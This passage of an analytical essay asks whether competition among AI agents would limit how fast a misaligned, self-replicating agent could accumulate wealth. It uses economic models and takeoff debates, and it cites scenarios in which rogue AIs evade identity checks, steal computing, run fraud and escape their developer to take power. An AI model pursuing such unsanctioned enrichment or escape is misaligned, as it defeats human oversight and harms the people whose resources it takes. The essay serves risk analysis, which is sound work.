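# Competition among AI agents as a limit on how fast a misaligned one can gain wealth

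## The argument and its premises

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or a bank account. A misaligned agent is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Money would help with nearly any such goal because it buys computing, services and human help, so people who study the loss of control over AI have asked how quickly a misaligned agent could get rich. Pessimists argue that a fast and tireless agent could outwork its human competitors and keep reinvesting its profits until it became very wealthy. Sceptics reply that by the time such an agent exists, many other systems with similar skills will be looking for the same profits and will bid them away.

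### An agent that has to pay its own way

An AI that wants to expand while running on rented servers outside its developer's control must pay for its own computing. Margot Stakenborg's *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that safety discussions tend to skip the question of how a dangerous agent would do this. The cost depends on what the agent runs. *The Next Ecology*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, puts the hardware for a frontier model at about a million dollars, which it considers out of reach even for a group of agents willing to commit some crime. It also finds it plausible that a model doing online jobs could earn enough in a month to cover its own subscription. Both figures are rough guesses, but they suggest that an agent able to cover its subscription would still need far more money to buy the hardware for a frontier model.

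METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, at first expected this gap to hold agents back, but its researchers later concluded that even fairly weak agents could find significant revenue "in a world like today's" (METR, 2024). They gave email fraud as an example: agents that took 5% of the market for scams in which a criminal poses as a business contact would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This estimate does not show that an agent could win that share against other agents. The conclusion is also about a world like that of 2024, and a world with many capable agents would not be much like it.

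An invented example shows how competition would slow the agent's growth. Suppose one copy of the agent costs $3,000 a month to run, payable in advance, and earns $4,000 from freelance work by the end of the month. Its *return*, meaning profit over a period divided by the capital or computing cost put in, is $1,000 on $3,000, or 33% a month. Its *margin*, meaning price minus cost as a share of price, is 25%. If the agent spends everything on more copies, and each copy finds work at the same pay, the number of copies doubles roughly every two and a half months, and one copy becomes about 32 in a year. If rivals push the pay for the same work down to $3,150, the return drops to 5% a month, doubling takes 14 months, and a year of reinvestment does not produce a second copy. If pay falls to $3,000, the agent covers its costs but does not grow.

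Freelance pay is only one source of income. A trader can also profit from an *edge*, an advantage in information, speed or skill that lets it earn more than the market pays for risk. Deloitte's *Money-making bots* (2021) describes ticket scalpers whose edge is speed, because their software buys seats in bulk the moment a sale opens. It cites a $10,000 boxing seat that was listed on a resale site for over $140,000. Buying a seat at the box office and selling it for more elsewhere is *arbitrage*, a profit from a price difference between two equivalent assets or markets. At the asking price, the margin would have been about 93% and the return about 1,300%, but the seat may not have sold at that price, and a scalper who finds no buyer loses what the seat cost.

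### The argument in steps

Sceptics of fast enrichment reason roughly as follows.

1. Capable agents are common. Many firms and individuals run systems about as good as the misaligned one.
2. Those agents see the same opportunities, because they read the same job boards, prices and news.
3. Entry is cheap. Whoever spots a profit can put another agent to work on it at little cost.
4. Prices adjust. As more agents offer the same work or make the same trade, the pay falls or the price gap closes.
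5. So no single agent earns much above its costs for long, and none grows quickly out of its earnings.

Steps 3 and 4 describe what economists call *free entry*, the condition in which anyone who sees a profit can start competing for it at the same cost. For example, if a busy square has one profitable coffee cart and no licensing rule, more carts will arrive until an owner earns only about what she could have earned elsewhere with the same time and money.

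The first premise has considerable support among people who worry about runaway agents. In *Import AI 443*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that once open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are good enough to support autonomous agents, nobody will be able to control those agents through proprietary platforms, and they will multiply as far as the available computing allows. Clark meant this as a warning, but it also supports the sceptics' claim that a misaligned agent would have rivals, since the conditions that let one uncontrolled agent run cheaply would also let thousands of other people run their own.

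Much less has been written in support of the second premise, and it may be the weakest of the four. Stakenborg's cost model gives one reason to believe it. The dominant parameter in the model is the agent's reliability horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Tasks far beyond that horizon become very expensive, so an agent short of money would look for brief, well-defined jobs, which are also the jobs that every other agent finds easiest. In *Agentic mess*, a fictional scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, agents also compete for what they buy. They drive up the prices of the same scarce goods and block one another's access to computing. Rivals can thus both lower an agent's earnings and raise its costs.

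The evidence that entry is cheap is mixed. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", an economics paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to the limits of human attention. If this is right, work becomes cheap for everyone to produce, but persuading a customer that it is sound remains expensive. An agent with no legal identity cannot offer the name and contract that an established firm can, so the verification cost weighs on it more than on its lawful rivals, some of which may keep healthy margins because customers trust them. Access to money has been another barrier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) quotes the view that agents' inability to hold and spend currency is a "huge limiting factor", and describes efforts to remove it through both blockchains and ordinary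 finance. Those efforts would help the misaligned agent and its competitors equally.

The same goes for the ability to expand at will. *The capitalist agent* imagines an AI that runs a company solely to make money and creates fake sales representatives in any language, so that it can sell internationally at once. This would give the company a large advantage over human-run companies, but not over others built on the same model, which could do the same.

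Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the standard reasoning for the price step (step 4). If AI can fully replace human labour, deploying it widely would greatly increase the supply of labour. The marginal product of labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker, would then fall, and wages would fall with it. The essay says this happens unless capital or technology grows enough to offset the added workers. A boom in data centres, factories and new products could keep wages up for years even if agents were widely deployed. Step 4 is therefore more likely to hold for a single job or trade, where newcomers can enter faster than demand grows, than for the economy as a whole.

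### The exchange on LessWrong

Two commenters had a short version of this dispute under "The Agentic Clusterfuck", a post on the online forum LessWrong. One argued that firms can start a new AI worker for less than a lone agent pays to stay running. The other replied that legitimate businesses will not use up the criminal opportunities.

The first commenter's point goes further than the free-entry argument, which assumes that competitors have equal costs. The invented agent's bill is $3,000 a month. If firms with bulk rates and no need to hide can run the same model for $2,000, competition among them pushes the pay for the work down towards $2,000. At that price the lone agent loses $1,000 a month on every copy, and it shuts down when its savings run out. Hiding puts it at a further disadvantage. James Stanley, writing about businesses that no human owns, pointed out that such a business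 cannot respond to a successful hack and becomes the hacker's property. A firm has staff who notice the hack and eventually regain control.

The reply is that this argument holds for lawful work but does not cover everything an agent could do for money. The reply also has some force on costs, because an agent that steals its computing pays nothing for it, and a firm's bulk discount cannot match that. It does not settle whether human criminals with the same models would fill the illegal markets instead, which has to be checked against crime data.

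### Three claims that need separating

People who invoke competition tend to conflate three conclusions. The first is that absolute returns fall, meaning each agent earns less per dollar of computing than it would have earned alone. The second is that no agent outgrows its peers. The third, and most reassuring, is that misaligned agents as a group stay poor. The steps above directly support the first conclusion. They support the second only if agents have nearly equal costs and skills, and they do not establish the third.

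An agent's share of all wealth rises only if its wealth grows faster than total wealth. If it holds a share *s* and its wealth grows at rate *g* while total wealth grows at rate *G*, its share after one period is *s*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *G*). If every agent doubles its money each month, no agent's share changes. If returns are low, a slightly better agent still gains share, but slowly. An agent that starts with 1% of all wealth and earns 8% a year while everyone else earns 5% needs about 85 years to reach 10%. If it earns 50% a year instead, it needs less than seven. Low returns therefore slow an agent's rise mainly by limiting how much returns can differ between agents.

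Free entry limits how much each agent can save, but it doesn't limit the number of agents, so a group of them could still control substantial resources. In the harsh version of the invented case, each copy earns $3,150 a month on costs of $3,000, leaving a profit of $150. If 70,000 misaligned agents did this, and there were enough work for them all at that price, together they would make $126 million a year and control about $2.5 billion worth of computing a year. If pay fell to exactly $3,000, they would make no profit but would still control the computing, and they could put part of their working time to other uses.

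The figure of 70,000 comes from *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario with forecasts attached. It imagines about 100,000 self-replicating AIs at large by November 2026, with 70% of them devoted to earning money and spending most of their income on more computing. The population reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year, as it approaches what Ånestrand calls saturation, the point at which bottlenecks make further increases difficult. In the early months, these AIs remain significantly less capable than the systems inside the leading laboratories. For more than a year no single rogue gets far ahead of the others, yet the group becomes a serious problem for governments. In October 2027 Agent-4, the most sophisticated AI yet built, escapes from its developer and starts work on a still more capable successor, which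 eventually negotiates a settlement that grants it territory in space. The scenario's dates were early: in August 2026, *The Next Ecology* still predicted the first self-replicating models only by the end of 2027. But the months before Agent-4's escape illustrate how the claim about peers can be true while the claim about the group is false.

Something other than competition has to keep misaligned agents poor as a group. There might be few of them, they might face higher costs than lawful agents, as the first LessWrong commenter supposed, or the authorities might cut them off from customers and servers. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments try to cut them off by requiring identity checks on buyers of computing and making it a crime to pay a rogue AI, but many of the agents get around the rules.

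The argument also depends on what counts as one agent. Most of Ånestrand's money-makers send funds to the separate humans who launched them, so nobody controls their combined wealth. But seventy thousand copies of one system with one goal would make that system rich, even if each copy earned no more than its rivals. For an AI that can copy itself, the claim that no agent outgrows its peers is of little use unless it holds for all the copies combined.

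### Where the replies strike

There are three common objections, each to a different premise. An agent with a large enough *capability lead* can do work and spot trades that its rivals cannot, so agents capable enough to compete with it are not common. *Secrecy* lets an agent keep a discovery from its rivals, so they do not see the same opportunities. And an agent willing to act *illegally* can enter markets that law-abiding firms avoid, so entry there is not easy for most of its competitors.

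A lead or a secret benefits one agent and loses its value as others catch up, so these two replies mostly concern whether a single agent can outgrow the rest. Every misaligned agent can choose to break the law, so doing so gives none of them an advantage over other misaligned agents, but it could raise the income of them all.

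## What economic theory says about returns when rivals can be copied

A lead or a secret is worth only what it adds to an agent's earnings after rivals have responded. Economists have standard models of that response for several ways of making money, and the number of rivals needed to remove a profit differs from model to model. When sellers compete on price alone, one rival with the same costs is enough. In a race for a single prize, two equal rivals together keep half of its value as profit, and ten together keep a tenth. When information is costly to find, some gross profit remains however many traders look for it.

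### Copyable labour

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages if workers could copy themselves as easily as people copy software. His workers are uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains. In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If contract law pays more than that, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and be repaid from its wages. She therefore keeps copying herself until pay falls to the minimum she would accept, and lawyers who want more lose their work. Wages fall this far even if only a few uploads behave this way, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

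Hanson added that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of that one upload, so its copies could hold most of the jobs in a trade even though each is poorly paid.

An AI agent has no living standard to maintain beyond its computing, so the minimum it must earn is lower. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that a copyable worker's wage would cover the rent and running costs of its hardware and an equal share of the training bill, which all the trained copies split. It would also include a premium just large enough to draw a second productive worker into the same trade.

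An example with invented numbers shows how little profit this leaves. Suppose again that each copy of an agent costs $3,000 a month to run. Training the agent to prepare tax returns costs $1.2 million. If the skill stays useful for a year and 1,000 copies use it, training adds $100 per copy per month. If a second supplier will enter only when the price exceeds these costs by at least $50, a month of one copy's tax work sells for $3,150. The supplier spends $3,100 and keeps $50, a return of about 1.6% a month.

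An Econlib post on Hanson's book *The Age of Em* quotes his argument that the usual wage premium for smarter workers would mostly vanish among emulated workers, because the most skilled would be as easy to copy as any others. His argument assumes that enough workers are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson (2000), in a mailing list reply, gave the general rule that once an innovation is available to all, competition drives the excess profit from using it to zero. That rule covers a capable model that anyone can download, but not one that only a single company or fugitive can run.

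Korinek and Suh (2024) reached a related result for a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, production combines many small tasks. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. While machines can do few tasks, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. Once machines can do a large enough share, some people have to take tasks that machines also do, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. The threshold share is *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks.

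Wages can fall late and fast. In a numerical illustration with that ratio, Korinek and Suh found that wages rose until machines could do about 80% of tasks, then fell by about 85%. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes the same pattern, in which computers first raise the value of the human work they cannot yet do and later replace it. An agent selling work while wages are rising could charge prices still supported by the scarcity of human workers. Good freelance earnings from that period would therefore be weak evidence of earnings after the drop.

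*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most usable rule for the price of work that AI can do. Suppose a job takes *α* units of computing, and each unit could produce output worth *A* elsewhere in the economy. A person who does the job frees those *α* units, so competitive employers will pay that person *A* × *α*. An AI agent can charge the same amount, but it must pay *A* × *α* for the computing, so it makes no profit. If it can do the job with less computing than its rivals need, it keeps the difference.

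The gain from cheap AI work goes to the agent's customers or to the owners of the chips it runs on. In a hypothetical case, customers would pay up to $10 for a translation that uses $1 of computing, a figure that includes the chip owner's normal return. If there is enough computing for every translation, agents bid the price down to $1 and customers keep $9. If there is enough for only half of them, customers bid the price up towards $10. Agents then compete for the chips, which raises the rent on them by almost as much, and the owners collect close to $9. The agent earns nothing in either case unless it owns the chips.

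Korinek and Suh expect the windfall for owners of computing to be temporary. When a burst of progress makes many tasks automatable at once, computing is scarce and earns very high returns. Investors then build more of it until it pays no better than other capital, though the adjustment "may last long". In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing do well because it eventually becomes so abundant. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and that total computing could one day reach 10^54. Since wages depend on how much computing human labour saves, they become a negligible share of income, and the owners of computing receive almost all the rest.

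The two papers assume competitive markets in which each input earns exactly what it adds to output. This assumption rules out profit from the start, so neither paper proves that agents will earn none. Both papers work out where the money goes if the assumption holds. Restrepo also treats computing and human skill as the only scarce inputs in his main model, and says that part of his argument fails if other inputs are scarce too.

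Free entry also makes it costly to pursue a hidden goal. Hanson expected selection among uploads to eliminate spending on "frills" that do not contribute to long-term productivity. In a market where a month's work sells for the $3,000 it costs to produce, a copy that gives a tenth of its time to its own projects brings in $2,700 and loses $300. Seventy thousand such copies would lose $21 million a month, so they could use little of their computing for anything but paid work unless they had savings, stolen computing or some other income.

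### Selling against cheaper rivals

Hanson's formula calls for two productive workers in each trade, and the theory of price competition explains why two can be enough. In the simplest version, called Bertrand competition, all sellers offer the same thing, buyers take the lowest price, and each seller can serve the whole market. If two sellers have the same cost, each gains by slightly undercutting the other as long as the price exceeds that cost, so both end up selling at cost.

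When sellers have different costs, the one with the lowest cost sets its price just under the second-lowest cost, takes every order and earns the gap between the two costs on each sale. If the gap is very wide, it may do better with the lower price that a monopolist would choose. Only the size of the gap matters, so more rivals with higher costs than these two make no difference.

In a hypothetical market, a fugitive agent, meaning one that runs outside its developer's control, competes with several lawful firms. The firms pay $1.00 for the computing that a job needs. The fugitive pays $1.20 because it has to rent through intermediaries and move whenever a provider becomes suspicious. Competition among the firms pushes the price of a job down to $1.00, so the fugitive would lose 20 cents on each one. To break even, it has to do the job with a sixth less computing than the firms, since five-sixths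 of $1.20 is $1.00. If it needs a quarter less, it spends 90 cents and makes a profit of 10 cents per job, a return of 11%. If it needs half as much, it spends 60 cents and makes 40 cents, a return of 67%.

The fugitive loses these earnings when the firms learn the same method. If they also cut their computing by a quarter, their cost and the price both drop to 75 cents, and the fugitive, at 90 cents, loses money again. To keep earning, it needs an advantage over its rivals that is larger than its handicap, and it must renew that advantage each time they catch up.

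The fugitive could survive more easily if the lawful firms had limited capacity. Suppose customers want 1,000 jobs a day and the firms have enough computing for only 800. Customers must then buy the other 200 from a more expensive seller, so if all jobs sell at one price, that price rises to at least $1.20. The fugitive covers its costs, and the firms earn at least 20 cents a job. This would last until the firms got more computing, and a 20% profit gives them good reason to get it.

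Undercutting also requires sellers to be able to find out what others charge. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform on which AI agents bid for work. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and prices fell persistently. When it kept bids sealed, prices stayed higher and agents spent more time on training. The comparison varied what agents could see but did not give them different computing costs, so it supports the undercutting step but not the claim about who ends up with the gap.

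### Racing for a single prize

Many ways of making money have one winner. Only one buyer gets an underpriced concert ticket, and only the first trader to reach a price gap earns the full profit from closing it. The losers have still spent resources on their attempts. Economists analyse such cases as contests, and the most common model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock.

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out the Tullock contest formally. Each player *i* spends an amount *x*ᵢ, which it doesn't get back whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning is *x*ᵢ^*R* divided by the sum of the same expression for all players. The exponent *R* describes how strongly spending determines the winner. At *R* = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket.

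In the raffle, a player that spends *x* on a prize *V* while the others together spend *X* expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*. It should keep adding dollars until the last one raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when *VX*/(*x* + *X*)² = 1. In equilibrium with *n* equal players, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each player spends *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Each wins *V*/*n* on average, so its expected profit is *V*/*n*², a return of 1/(*n* − 1) on its spending.

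For an invented prize of $1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Equal contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $250 | 100% |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $10 | 11% |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | $0.10 | 1% |

*Rent dissipation* is the spending of a prize's value by those who compete to win it. A postulate associated with the legal scholar Richard Posner holds that total spending equals the value of the prize. In the raffle, total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches the prize's value as the number of players grows but never reaches it. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* states more generally that full dissipation cannot occur with finitely many players when each settles on one definite amount to spend. Entry costs can use up the remainder. If it costs $10 to enter the $1,000 race, players keep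 joining until there are ten. Together they spend $900 on the race and $100 on entry, and nobody makes a profit.

Real contestants may do worse than this. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys of laboratory experiments in which players spend more than the equilibrium amount. AI agents may or may not calculate more carefully than these players, but an agent that overspends lowers its rivals' profits as well as its own.

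Small contestants also risk running out of money before they win, even when their expected profit is positive. With 100 equal players, an agent that enters 100 such races spends $990 in total and has an expected profit of $10, but it has a 37% chance of winning none of them. A company with a credit line can borrow to get through a losing streak, but an agent that has to pay its server bill in advance may have to shut down before it wins.

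Returns change a good deal if one contestant is better than the others. If each dollar buys one of two rivals three times as many tickets as it buys the other, both spend $187.50 in equilibrium. The stronger player wins three times out of four and expects a profit of $562.50, a return of 300%. The weaker expects $62.50, or 33%. When they were equal, both expected $250. The stronger player gains partly because its rival, facing worse odds, now spends less.

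Adding weaker rivals does little to reduce this advantage. If the strong player faces nine contestants of ordinary effectiveness, it still expects about $460, and each of the nine expects $1.28. Against 99 it expects about $446, and its expected profit approaches $444 as the number of ordinary rivals grows. A second player with the same ability reduces the profit much more. The ordinary contestants then do best to drop out, and the two strong players expect $250 each. Ten strong players would be back to $10 each. Having many rivals therefore protects against a fast-growing agent only if some of them are about as capable as it is.

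A cost disadvantage works the same way in reverse. Suppose the fugitive pays $1.20 for effort that costs its rivals $1.00. Against one rival, it expects $207 from the $1,000 prize. Against five, it expects about $1, compared with $28 if its costs matched theirs. Against six or more, even its first dollar of effort would return less than a dollar on average, so it does best to stay out.

When *R* is infinite, the Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Two equal players who know each other's costs then expect no profit. If one is three times as effective as the other, it expects $667 of the $1,000, and the other expects nothing. A race that the faster player always wins, even by a small margin, therefore gives equal rivals less than the raffle does and gives a leader more.

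All these figures assume that contestants care only about average profit and that the prize is worth the same to each. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, allows the prize to differ between players and to depend on what they spend. Both would tend to hurt a fugitive agent, because a winning trade is worth less to an agent that has trouble opening a bank account, and a price gap may shrink while several agents trade on it.

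### Paying for information

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a competitive market cannot always be in an equilibrium with no arbitrage profits if arbitrage is costly, because those who do the work would earn nothing for it. If agents bid away every profit from trading, none would have a reason to study prices, and prices would stop being accurate.

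Their model resolves the problem with what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Traders can pay to learn something about an asset's value, or infer what they can from its price for free. When few pay, the price carries little information and research is very profitable. As more pay, their trades move the price towards the true value, and traders who didn't pay can infer much of what the researchers learned. Random buying and selling by others keeps them from inferring all of it. The number of informed traders stops growing when the extra profit from research just covers its cost.

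In a hypothetical market, informed traders can together make $10,000 a month at the expense of uninformed ones, and they share it equally. Each pays $500 a month for research. With ten informed traders, each takes in $1,000 and clears $500, so others join. A twenty-first would lose money, because each share would fall to $476. With 20, informed traders still beat uninformed ones by $500 a month before costs, but they make no profit after paying for research.

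The Grossman–Stiglitz result guarantees only a gross profit from research, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to think that a clever AI could always make money in markets. An agent makes a net profit only if its research costs are lower than those of the last trader to find research worthwhile. In the example, an agent that can do the research for $300 clears $200 a month, while a fugitive agent that spends $600 on the same research loses $100.

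Cheap AI research would shrink even each trader's gross profit. If research costs fell to $50 for everyone, up to 200 traders could split the $10,000 and cover their costs, each taking in $50. The actual number of traders would be lower, because so many informed traders would make prices more accurate and leave less than $10,000 to share. Measuring how large trading edges are in practice and how long they last requires market records.

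### Where the erosion stops

The models assume that new rivals can get whatever the incumbent has. Some inputs, such as land or minerals, cannot be reproduced, and Korinek and Suh added one to their model. Its owners receive a constant share of output, 10% in their illustration, however many workers or machines are added. Competition between agents makes such an input more valuable, since they all need it. An agent could therefore profit from its rivals' growth by buying scarce inputs early, although a fugitive agent with no legal identity would find it hard to hold title to land or a mine.

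A scarce skill can have the same effect for a while. Restrepo describes a transition in which computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms. Workers earn a premium for the last essential task that machines cannot yet do, and they lose it suddenly when somebody automates that task. By the same logic, the first agent able to do the task could charge close to the old wage until a second agent learned how.

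Increasing returns to scale are another exception. In the basic models of both papers, doubling all inputs exactly doubles output, so a large seller has no cost advantage over a small one. Training costs give it one, because a larger seller spreads them over more copies. In the tax example, a supplier with 1,000 copies pays $100 per copy each month for training, and a supplier with 10,000 copies pays $10. The larger supplier can price just under the smaller one's cost and keep nearly $90 per copy, or about $900,000 a month. Hanson compared the economics of training uploads to that of software, which sells for well above the cost of one more copy. He thought some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make so that they could control prices. Separate sellers could try to control prices by colluding.

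Restrepo finds increasing returns in research as well. When some computing goes to science, the discoveries make all the computing used in production more productive, so output grows faster than computing does. He assumes that everyone can use the discoveries. If one system could keep its discoveries private, the same mechanism would widen its lead.

Reputation lets an established seller charge more than an equally good newcomer. The simulated platform of Chiu and colleagues ranked bids by a score that weighted reputation at 0.6 and price at 0.4. Ignoring the random element they added, an agent with half its rival's reputation has to bid about 35% of the rival's price to rank level with it. Agents could also take several jobs at once, so those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. In runs with simple agents that chose at random, they measured concentration with the Gini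 coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills, each with its own reputation score. A fugitive AI that has to keep changing its name could not build up such a score.

Barriers to entry keep rivals out altogether. Hanson thought that if uploading a person were very expensive, or hardware were already very cheap when uploading began, copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the labour niches, because they would have more experience and a proven record. A delay in uploading would strengthen their advantage, since hardware would keep getting cheaper. Licences, patents and identity checks can also hold prices above cost, which mostly benefits firms that can satisfy them. Criminal law, by contrast, keeps those firms out of illegal markets.

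## Whether a lead in capability lets one system outgrow the rest

An agent's share of total wealth rises only while its wealth grows faster than everyone else's, so the effect of a capability lead depends on how much extra growth it brings and how long it lasts. Let *r* be the ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's combined. If the agent's wealth grows at rate *g* in a month and everyone else's grows at rate *G*, *r* changes by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *G*). The agent owns half of all wealth when *r* reaches 1.

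For an agent that starts with one millionth of all wealth, *r* has to rise about a millionfold. This takes about 145 months, or twelve years, if *r* grows by 10% a month (a 10% monthly advantage). It takes about 20 months if *r* doubles every month, and almost 116 years with a 1% advantage. Even an agent that starts with a billionth of all wealth needs only ten more months at the doubling rate.

A lead may not last that long. The next table shows the share of all wealth an agent would hold if it started with one millionth of it and lost its advantage after a fixed time.

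| Lead lasts | Share with a 10% monthly advantage | Share if *r* doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 millionths | 8 millionths |
| 6 months | 1.8 millionths | 64 millionths |
| 12 months | 3.1 millionths | 0.4% |
| 24 months | 9.8 millionths | 94% |

A lead of a year or two makes an agent dominant only if the lead also makes its wealth grow extraordinarily fast. That growth is hard to sustain because the agent has to find profitable uses for more and more money. The freelance agent in the earlier example doubled its number of copies every two and a half months, but only as long as each new copy found work at full pay.

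To outgrow everyone else, an AI system would have to outgrow both rival AI systems and the human economy. AI agents as a group could outgrow the human economy without any of them gaining on the others. A capability lead affects the gap between agents, and researchers disagree about how large that gap is likely to be.

### Weaker systems that arrive first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument against a large gap. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year before it reached 100%.

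In the essay, Christiano argued that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the earlier developer would have had six months of "absurd profits". This applies free entry to building AI systems. By the time the strongest system arrives, its predecessors have taken the easiest opportunities, and their owners have grown rich from them. In the notation above, the predecessors raise *G*.

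Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, went through it section by section and rejected most of it. He mainly objected that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of their impact. He also knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's market value.

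Yudkowsky also argued that feedback loops have thresholds. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average behaves very differently from one in which it produces 1.001, and he expected the same of an AI that improves itself. How much the threshold matters depends on the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a quantity multiplied by 1.001 each round is about 22,000 times larger, while one multiplied by 0.999 has almost disappeared. A nuclear pile goes through that many rounds quickly. An agent that reinvests its profits once a month has only twelve rounds a year, after which the two cases differ by less than 3%. The threshold argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that rewrites its own software many times a day than for one that compounds money.

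Two of his other objections concern whether the weaker systems would compete at all. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything would act, so the weaker one might never go after the money. Regulation could also keep useful systems off the market. For example, an AI able to drive cars earns nothing if officials don't allow it on the roads.

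Yudkowsky conceded that someone might deploy a superhuman translator six months before the end of the world and make a lot of money. He thought this made no difference, because he expected a later system to improve itself, develop advanced nanotechnology and kill everyone without first earning money in markets. His argument is mostly that a dangerous AI would not need to get rich, and it gives much less reason to think that an AI that did need money would have few competitors.

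Christiano expected coding assistants to start out weak, improve gradually, and speed up programming considerably before anything more drastic happened. Coding tools have since improved through many releases by several firms, which fits his forecast. In 2021, he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he thought the total could reach trillions. A new system would then have to outdo an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it. He thought this would make sudden jumps rarer, since fast progress is easier on problems that few people have spent money on.

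### When rivals can use the same strategy

Christiano later considered what would happen if misaligned AIs and people with trustworthy AI helpers each controlled part of the world's resources. The premise of *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is that, for any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could follow an equivalent plan and gain about as much. He meant flexible influence, such as money, which its owner can later put to many uses.

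The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. The argument relies on symmetry between the players, and Christiano's version relies on a similar symmetry between investors.

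Suppose a misaligned agent has $1 million, everyone else has $99 million, and the agent finds a way to earn 8% a month. If the others copy it and earn the same, everyone's money doubles in about nine months and the agent still holds 1%. Its share grows only while the others cannot or will not copy it. Jessica Taylor's formal result behind this idea covers a narrow class of games, so the idea applies to real economies only by analogy.

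Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which would affect wealth. One is that trustworthy AI may be less capable, for instance because it must wait for human approval. Another is that a misaligned AI may care more about the distant future and so save more. Christiano thought this greater patience would give the misaligned AI a one-time advantage but leave the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, called this "too glib".

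An agent that saves a larger share of its income than everyone else will own a growing share of all wealth for as long as that difference lasts, but the growth is slow. Suppose everyone earns 5% a month on their wealth, the agent reinvests all of this income, and everyone else spends a third of theirs. The agent's wealth then grows about 1.6% a month relative to everyone else's, so it needs about 72 years to go from one millionth of all wealth to half.

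Wei Dai argued that people make strategic mistakes, which an AI built to respect its user's wishes would repeat, and that some strategies might be too subtle for people to recognise, let alone copy. Christiano replied that the user would not have to choose the strategy. The instruction would be closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", and the AI would work out how. This reply is convincing if the user's AI is about as capable as the misaligned one. If the misaligned AI is more capable, the user may not have a system that can understand its strategy.

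In the same discussion, Christiano said that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The AI would then gain wealth without having to outgrow its competitors. If people entrusted a tenth of a percent of the world's wealth to an agent that previously held a millionth, its share would rise about a thousandfold at once. With a 10% monthly growth advantage, the same rise would take six years.

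### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of gradual progress but didn't think it ruled out a dominant system. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project or AI would be able to take over the world, even if progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A "decisive strategic advantage" is an advantage large enough for world domination, and the term covers weapons and political influence as well as money.

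He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He reasoned that if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

Kokotajlo's toy model shows that one project can outgrow every rival without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. This answers a common objection, that no single project could innovate that fast. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. If one project has more private discoveries than any rival, it has more to work with than any of them, even if the others together discover more. The extra discoveries also help it make new ones faster, so its lead grows.

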